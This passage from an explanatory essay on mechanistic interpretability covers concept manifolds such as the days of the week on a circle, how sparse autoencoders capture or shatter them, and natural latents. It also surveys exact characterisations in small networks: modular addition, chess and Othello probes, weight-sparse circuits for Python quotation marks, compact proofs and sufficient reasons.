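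An atom's value is also a number, so "food" could be atomic and still leave it unclear whether chewing gum counts. The evidence comes only from embedding models, so nobody knows yet whether the results hold for the layers inside a model that writes text.

When one atom implies another, the theory no longer fully determines their directions and strengths, but it still determines the inputs each feature fires on, which are what a definition has to describe. For example, if "potatoes" never occurs without "food", a dictionary can subtract some of the food direction from the potato direction and raise the value of "food" whenever potatoes are present, without changing the representation. Both features still fire on exactly the same inputs as before.

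### Concepts that are curves

Both sides so far have assumed that a feature is a direction, but a third group of researchers thinks it often isn't. In 2024, Engels and colleagues found a cluster of SAE features in GPT-2 that together arrange the days of the week in a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. A curve or surface like this, with the values of one concept laid out along it, is called a concept manifold.

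A circle contains many possible features. Suppose the seven days are equally spaced on a circle of radius 1. Along the direction that points at Wednesday, Wednesday scores 1, Tuesday and Thursday 0.62, Monday and Friday −0.22, and the weekend −0.90, so a threshold of 0.7 defines "the day is Wednesday" exactly. But we could equally choose the direction halfway between Wednesday and Thursday, and the same threshold would then pick out both days. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Olah describes a manifold like this circle as a continuous family of one-dimensional features, none of which is privileged. He adds that if a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence that the circle is a real unit rather than seven features side by side.

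Unlike a definition of a feature, a definition of a manifold would have to state which quantity the manifold represents and which value each point corresponds to, as a thermometer's scale assigns a temperature to each mark.

Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026) shows what can go wrong when researchers treat a curve as a straight line. Goodfire trained a small network on a simulated car in a valley. The network predicts the next image from an image of the car and an instruction to accelerate left or right. Its internal states for the car's positions lie along a curve. When the researchers moved the internal state along this curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly over the hills. Moving the state in a straight line between two positions garbled the image along the way. Some straight paths crossed another part of the curve, and the car jumped to the position represented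 there.

The circle of days shows why. Halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday, the state is only 0.22 from the centre, far from where any day lies. The network has never had to process such a state, so there is no reason to expect its output to make sense.

The car is a toy example, but there are similar results for language models. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports curved arrangements of days, temperatures, ages and colours in Llama 3.1 8B. Moving the model's internal state from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday changed its predictions smoothly. According to Goodfire (2026), steering along such curves also changes behaviour more cleanly than steering in a straight line.

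### Do SAEs break the curves?

Goodfire's researchers argue that SAEs "shatter" manifolds. In one language model, they found a region that orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". They list 23 SAE features that help reconstruct this region. The features' automatic labels include words beginning with "Hor", the word "Corporate" and descriptions of right triangles, but none is about rhyme. Each label may be accurate where its feature fires, but someone who read all 23 would probably not guess what the region represents.

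Bhalla and colleagues, most of whom also work at Goodfire, give a fuller answer that is more favourable to SAEs. They distinguish three ways for an SAE to represent a manifold. In compact capture, the same few features are active everywhere on the manifold and serve as coordinates. In shattering, every small stretch has its own feature. In dilution, which lies between the two, many partly overlapping features each cover a region. On synthetic data with known shapes, the result depended on how many features the SAE could use at once, and only a middle range gave compact capture.

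In Llama, five types of SAE all produced dilution, meaning that recovering a manifold took many more features than it has dimensions. For calendar years, most SAEs had some features that track the last digit, firing every ten years, and others that track the decade. A feature for years ending in 7 would have a sharp definition, but it alone wouldn't show that the model arranges years along a curve. For temperature, Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes one feature for cold weather at one end and another for extreme heat at the other.

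The geometry is therefore still present, spread over a group of features that can often be recovered. Bhalla and colleagues recorded which features fire together and fitted a model that gives each pair a coupling. After allowing for all the other features, the coupling is positive if one feature's firing makes the other's more likely and negative if it makes it less likely. Strong couplings of either sign suggest that two features belong to the same manifold, since features for neighbouring stretches of a manifold may never fire at once. The method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias that had not been specified in advance, and an unexpected one for degrees of measurement error in scientific writing. The researchers still call it a workaround, because features that serve several purposes blur the groups.

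They also offer an explanation for the disagreement between seeds. Seven overlapping features can cover a circle starting from any point, so two SAEs may divide the same circle in different places without either being wrong. Their features would then have different definitions even though the circle itself has a single definition.

Peng and colleagues reply that curves are compatible with atoms. Suppose each day of the week has its own direction, at right angles to the others, and text that activates "Tuesday" often weakly activates "Monday" and "Wednesday" too, and so on for the other days. The representations will then form a loop, even though the directions themselves are not arranged in a circle. Peng and colleagues showed that small sets of their features reproduce the curved arrangements for dates and colours. A curve in a plot is therefore not enough to decide between the two views.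 The steering experiments aren't enough either, because even if the atom view is right, a straight path could produce a combination of atoms that never occurs in real text.

### When two learners must agree

Comparing SAEs can show how often features recur, but not whether they must recur. John Wentworth and David Lorell have studied this question in a more general setting, where two learners make the same predictions about the world but may use different internal variables. They give conditions under which one learner's variable must be a function of the other's.

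A variable L is a natural latent of two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, such as the two halves of a book, if it meets two conditions. First, X₁ and X₂ are independent given L, so L accounts for everything they have in common. Second, either part alone is enough to work out L.

Now let M be another learner's variable, and suppose only that it meets the first condition, so the two halves vary independently once M is fixed. Then M determines L. If L could still take two values with M fixed, the first half might indicate one while the second half indicated the other. But both halves always give the same L, so L can have only one value for each value of M. If L and M are both natural latents, each determines the other, so the two learners' variables correspond exactly.

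The result also holds approximately. In terms of information, it becomes

H(L | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(L | X₁) + H(L | X₂)

The left side is the uncertainty about L once M is known. The first term on the right is the information that the two halves still share given M, and the other two are the uncertainty about L after seeing each half alone. If all three terms on the right are small, M can be translated into L almost perfectly.

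Real data rarely meet both conditions. Half a book is enough to identify its language, but the two halves also share an author, a subject and characters, so knowing the language doesn't make them independent. Adding these shared features to L brings the halves closer to independence given L, but then one half may not be enough to determine L, for example if a character appears only in the other half.

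One of the conditions can still be useful alone. Either half of a book reveals its language, so if a learner's variables account for everything the halves share, those variables must determine the language. Every good enough model of text should therefore encode whether a passage is in Arabic. The theorem doesn't require this information to be in a single neuron or direction. For many finer concepts, such as irony, half a book may not be enough to tell whether the concept applies.

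## Where have exact characterisations been found?

The most exact characterisations come from small networks trained on tasks with formal rules, such as arithmetic, board games and the syntax of computer code. The important concepts in these tasks already have definitions, so researchers can measure how closely a network's internals match them without first agreeing on what a word like "irony" covers.

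### Addition on a circle

Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours. The sum of 100 and 50 is 150, or one full turn plus 37, so the answer is 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The model first memorised those sums and only much later learned to answer the rest, a pattern known as grokking. The researchers then worked out from the weights how it adds.

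The network represents each number a by two values, cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. These are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and adding 1 to a moves the point by k/113 of a turn. The attention heads and neurons combine the values for a and b to get the coordinates of their sum:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

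The output weights then give every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

For any particular c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so this is just a weighted sum of the two coordinates.

The score is highest for the right answer because a cosine reaches 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns. The angle is k(a + b − c)/113 turns. Since 113 is prime and k is between 1 and 112, this is a whole number only if 113 divides a + b − c, which means c is the sum of a and b modulo 113.

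One value of k would be enough in principle, but the best wrong answer would score 0.998 against 1 for the right one. The network uses five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds the five waves. If they have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6, because the waves all peak together only at the right answer.

This formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's scores, over all 1.4 million combinations of a, b and c. Nanda and colleagues also replaced or removed parts of the network and measured its prediction loss. Guessing at random would give a loss of 4.73.

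| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the scores with the formula | 0.00000005 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions that carry the five waves | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

The ten directions are therefore sufficient and necessary for the network's success. The formula does slightly better than the network, so the 5% of variance it misses does not help the network.

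The formulas for the individual parts are less exact. For each of the ten directions, the matching sine or cosine of a + b explains 93–98% of the variance. The 433 neurons are those for which a formula with a single k explains more than 85% of the variance, which leaves 79 neurons without a good formula. None of these formulas corresponds to an everyday word. They also describe how strongly a neuron or direction is active on every input, whereas a condition for firing would describe only when it is active.

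Finding such a formula depends on choosing the right way to describe the inputs. Networks also learn to multiply modulo a prime, but researchers who looked for the same waves found a messy mixture of all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this mixture came from the method of analysis. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying numbers therefore means adding their exponents. The paper analyses the network in terms of these exponents and finds a few clean waves again.

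The same algorithm also appears in very different networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds these trigonometric identities in a model that generates images of the answers. But according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier work showed that changing the training settings can produce a different mechanism for modular addition. So an exact characterisation of one network may not apply to another that gives the same answers.

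### Knights, discs and pins

Board games have richer concepts than arithmetic, and these can still be defined exactly. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced a transformer trained only on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which players capture discs by trapping them between their own. A probe can still recover the board position from the network's activations.

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used this Othello model and a similar chess model to test sparse autoencoders. They wrote each concept, such as "there is a white knight on f3", as a function that returns 1 or 0 for any board. There are 768 of these functions for chess (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares) and 128 for Othello.

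They scored the SAEs in two ways. Coverage is the F1 of the single feature that best matches each concept, averaged over all concepts. For board reconstruction, they took all the features that indicated a concept with a precision of at least 0.95 in 1,000 games, then predicted that the concept was present in new games whenever any of those features fired. The table shows the best results.

| | Linear probe | SAE on the trained network | SAE on a network with random weights |
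|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, chess | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Coverage, Othello | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Reconstruction, chess | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Reconstruction, Othello | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

The linear probes show that the trained networks represent each of these concepts nearly exactly, along one direction. Yet the best single SAE feature has an average F1 of only about 0.5. Low recall probably explains much of the gap. A feature might fire only when there is a knight on f3 and a pawn on e4, so it has no false positives for the knight but misses it when there is no pawn on e4. Joining many such features with "or" recovers most of the board. An SAE may therefore not have a feature for a concept, even when the concept has an exact definition and the network represents it almost perfectly.

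The random network scores far lower than the trained one. Automatically written descriptions of SAE features had not shown such a clear difference in large language models, so formal definitions are a more demanding test here.

Some features match more complicated concepts, such as a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board. Features tend to represent the board from the point of view of the player about to move, so "my king is pinned" fits better than "the white king is pinned". Karvonen and colleagues avoided this complication by using only positions where White moves next. Their scores cover only the concepts they listed, so a feature with an exact but unfamiliar definition would not count towards them.

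The results may not carry over directly to language. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that far more SAE features are active at once in an Othello model than in language models, especially in the middle layers. This could make the Othello model's features harder to separate.

### A circuit that closes quotation marks

Computer code is closer to ordinary language, but much of its syntax has exact rules. In Python, text that opens with a single or double quotation mark must close with the same kind. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at OpenAI on Python code. After every training step, they set most of the weights to zero, keeping only the largest in each table. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron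 connects to only a few others.

They then looked for the smallest circuit (part of the model) that can do a simple task, such as choosing the right closing quotation mark after `print("hello`. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes (neurons and other single values) and 9 connections, and works as follows.

1. In the first layer of neurons, one neuron becomes positive on any opening quotation mark. Another becomes positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
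2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal from there to the current position, where a positive value raises the score of a double closing mark and a negative value raises that of a single one.

Gao and colleagues tested whether a circuit is sufficient by fixing every other node at its average value and checking that the model could still do the task. They required a loss of at most 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 for the right answer. To test whether the circuit is necessary, they fixed only its nodes, and performance collapsed. Across 20 tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict code equally well.

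These tests cover only the chosen tasks. On Python code in general, one value in the circuit is positive inside double-quoted text, negative inside single-quoted text and near zero elsewhere, but the researchers picked this value as an especially clean example. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the task of closing quotation marks uses only 9 of them.

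Another circuit shows how knowing the mechanism can correct a description. The circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two, and a value inside it seems to represent how deeply the list is nested. But the model computes this value by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. One opening bracket in 10 tokens gives 0.1, while two in 40 tokens give 0.05, so a long nested list can produce a lower value than a short flat one. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. "The share of tokens that are opening brackets" is therefore a better definition than "nesting depth", though the two would be hard to tell apart on short lists.

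They also point out that a full explanation must do more than show that a node is active if and only if a concept is present. It must also say why the node is active to that degree, or show that the degree makes no difference. They tested the second possibility by allowing each node only two values, "on" and "off". The circuits still worked for many tasks, but not all. The bracket circuit needs at least three values, to distinguish text outside a list, in a flat list and in a nested list. The circuits also do not fully pass a stricter test, in which each irrelevant node's value is replaced with any value it takes on real code, instead of its average.

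### Proving that an explanation is right

A mathematical proof can cover every input, while ablations test an explanation only on a sample. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention head and no ordinary neurons. The head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so 12 gets nearly 12 times as much weight as 10.

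Running a model on all 16.8 million inputs can prove its accuracy without any understanding of how it works. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. To show that the model is right about 50, 3, 7 and 20, the proof only has to check simpler sequences that contain 50, 20 and either 3 or 7, but not both. Even shorter proofs use an explanation of how the model works, for example by treating the attention weight on a number as depending only on that number's size.

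| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Test every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Test sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the explanation of how attention works | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Simplify the model further | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, but the accuracy it guarantees is lower by less than five percentage points. The third is 16 times shorter than the second, and the accuracy it guarantees is lower by another 25 points. The models' real accuracy is the same in all three cases.

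Short proofs guarantee less because they must allow for the worst case in everything the explanation leaves out. Ten unexplained errors of 0.1 each usually add up to about 0.3 if their signs are random, but a proof that doesn't account for the signs can only guarantee that the total is at most 1. Gross and colleagues found that when they simplified several tables of weights separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

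Among proofs of the same kind and length, those based on a more faithful explanation gave stronger guarantees. By this method, an explanation is therefore good if it allows a proof that is both short and tight. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that researchers can use the method to grade an explanation however they found it.

### Sufficient reasons for one decision

A definition covers all inputs, whereas a sufficient reason gives an exact explanation of a single decision. It is a set of input values that fixes the network's output, whatever the remaining inputs are. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) study sufficient reasons in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*.

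Take a unit that fires when at least two of its three inputs are 1, and give it the input (1, 1, 0).

| Values held fixed | Possible inputs | Does the unit always fire? |
|---|---|---|
| First is 1 | (1,0,0), (1,0,1), (1,1,0), (1,1,1) | No, not on (1,0,0) |
| First is 1, third is 0 | (1,0,0), (1,1,0) | No, not on (1,0,0) |
| First is 1, second is 1 | (1,1,0), (1,1,1) | Yes |

For a unit that fires when at least two of its three inputs are 1, the smallest sufficient reason for firing on (1, 1, 0) is that the first two inputs are 1. On (1, 1, 1) there are three smallest reasons, one for each pair of inputs. Joining the three pairs with "or" gives an exact definition of the unit, although no single pair is necessary. A single decision can have a short reason even when the list of all reasons is very long. For a unit that needs at least 10 of 20 properties, ten properties are enough to explain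 any one firing, but the full list has 184,756 reasons.

For a single neuron with a threshold (a perceptron), a computer can quickly find a smallest sufficient reason. It ranks the input values by how much each supports the decision and fixes them one at a time, starting with the strongest. After each step, it sets the other inputs to their least favourable values and checks whether the output changes. Because the neuron computes a weighted sum, the least favourable value of one input doesn't depend on the others.

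In a network with hidden layers, the effect of one input can depend on the others. Even checking a proposed reason, meaning a set of input values that guarantees the output, may therefore require trying every combination of the remaining inputs. If 10 of 100 yes-or-no inputs are fixed, there are about 10²⁷ combinations of the rest. Barceló and colleagues prove that checking a reason is coNP-complete and that finding a smallest one is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which is believed to be harder. If P ≠ NP, as most experts believe, no method can do either quickly for every network.

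The difficulty begins with very small networks. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) gives a proof using just five perceptrons that decide by majority vote. One perceptron alone would be easy to explain, but the five are built so that finding their smallest sufficient reason means working out whether numbers from a list can add up to a target.

These results concern the worst case. A particular trained network may have enough structure for a program to find its reasons, and an input may have a short reason that is easy to check. But no fast, general method can be expected to provide exact reasons for every network and every input.

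### Words that matter only together

Li and Zhang (2023) argue in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* that a well-trained network's output for a given input is usually the sum of a few effects, each of which requires several parts of the input to be present together. For example, in "he is a green hand", "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner, though neither word means that alone.

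They measure the effect of a set S of input parts by masking some of the parts and comparing the outputs:

I(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} v(T)

Here v(T) is the output when only the parts in T are unmasked. If the network's score for "beginner" is 0 with both words masked, 0.2 with only "green" unmasked, 0.1 with only "hand" unmasked and 1.5 with both unmasked, their joint effect is 1.5 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0 = 1.2.

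The effects of all possible sets add up exactly to the output. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024) shows that this follows from the formula by algebra. It would hold for any function, so it alone is not evidence about the network. The evidence has to come from whether a few effects are enough and whether the same ones recur.

Li and Zhang tested networks on tabular data, images and three-dimensional shapes, and found only about 20 to 80 effects per input that were at least 5% as strong as the strongest. In most of their tests, a list of 30 to 100 sets covered more than 60–80% of the strong effects on inputs of the same category. Between 50% and 95% of one network's strong effects also appeared in another network trained for the same task, compared with usually less than 5% for randomly chosen sets. The strongest effects were the most likely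 to recur.

The pattern weakened when Li and Zhang trained networks with wrong labels or noisy inputs. It also nearly disappeared when colour alone was enough to classify the images, since the networks had little need to combine parts. Li and Zhang acknowledge that it is still hard to call these effects an essential explanation of a network.

The effects also depend on the value that replaces a masked input. Masking set pixels to zero in images of digits and replaced table entries with the average value. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), which applies the same method to the prompts of language models, proves that exchanging the masked and unmasked values turns an "or" into an "and". The researcher's choice of masked value therefore partly determines whether a network seems to use an "and" or an "or".

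Counting is also awkward to express in this form. The two-out-of-three unit has an effect of +1 for each pair of inputs and −2 for all three together. The 10-of-20 unit has 616,666 non-zero effects even though its rule fits in one line, so a short definition doesn't guarantee few effects. The effects also relate the network's input to its output, so they don't describe any feature inside it.

### Towards large language models

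These networks are small and their tasks have formal rules, but those two conditions alone don't make individual units easy to define. The board-game networks meet both, and their concepts still match directions much better than single SAE features. Pressure towards simplicity during training seems to help. The modular addition network learned its general method only when training penalised large weights or used another form of regularisation. The weight-sparse models are better evidence, because the researchers compared them with ordinary models that predict the same kind of code equally well. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in such models can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models.

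But Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and they don't expect weight-sparse models ever to match the best language models. They needed about a day of work to understand each of the three circuits they studied by hand. They also acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

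Sparse models might help to explain ordinary ones. In a preliminary experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with maps that translate between their activations. When they changed the value that represents the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted text with a single mark. A similar change to a feature for lines of code that should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

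Proofs are harder to extend. Four tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about 6 × 10¹⁸ inputs, which is too many to test, and unexplained errors accumulate over many layers. A proof of accuracy also requires a formal statement of which outputs are correct, which exists for closing a quotation mark but not for recognising sarcasm.

Gao and colleagues suggest training sparse models on narrow but important tasks, such as those involving deception or refusal. This could make the mechanism easier to understand, but it would not settle which cases count as deception.
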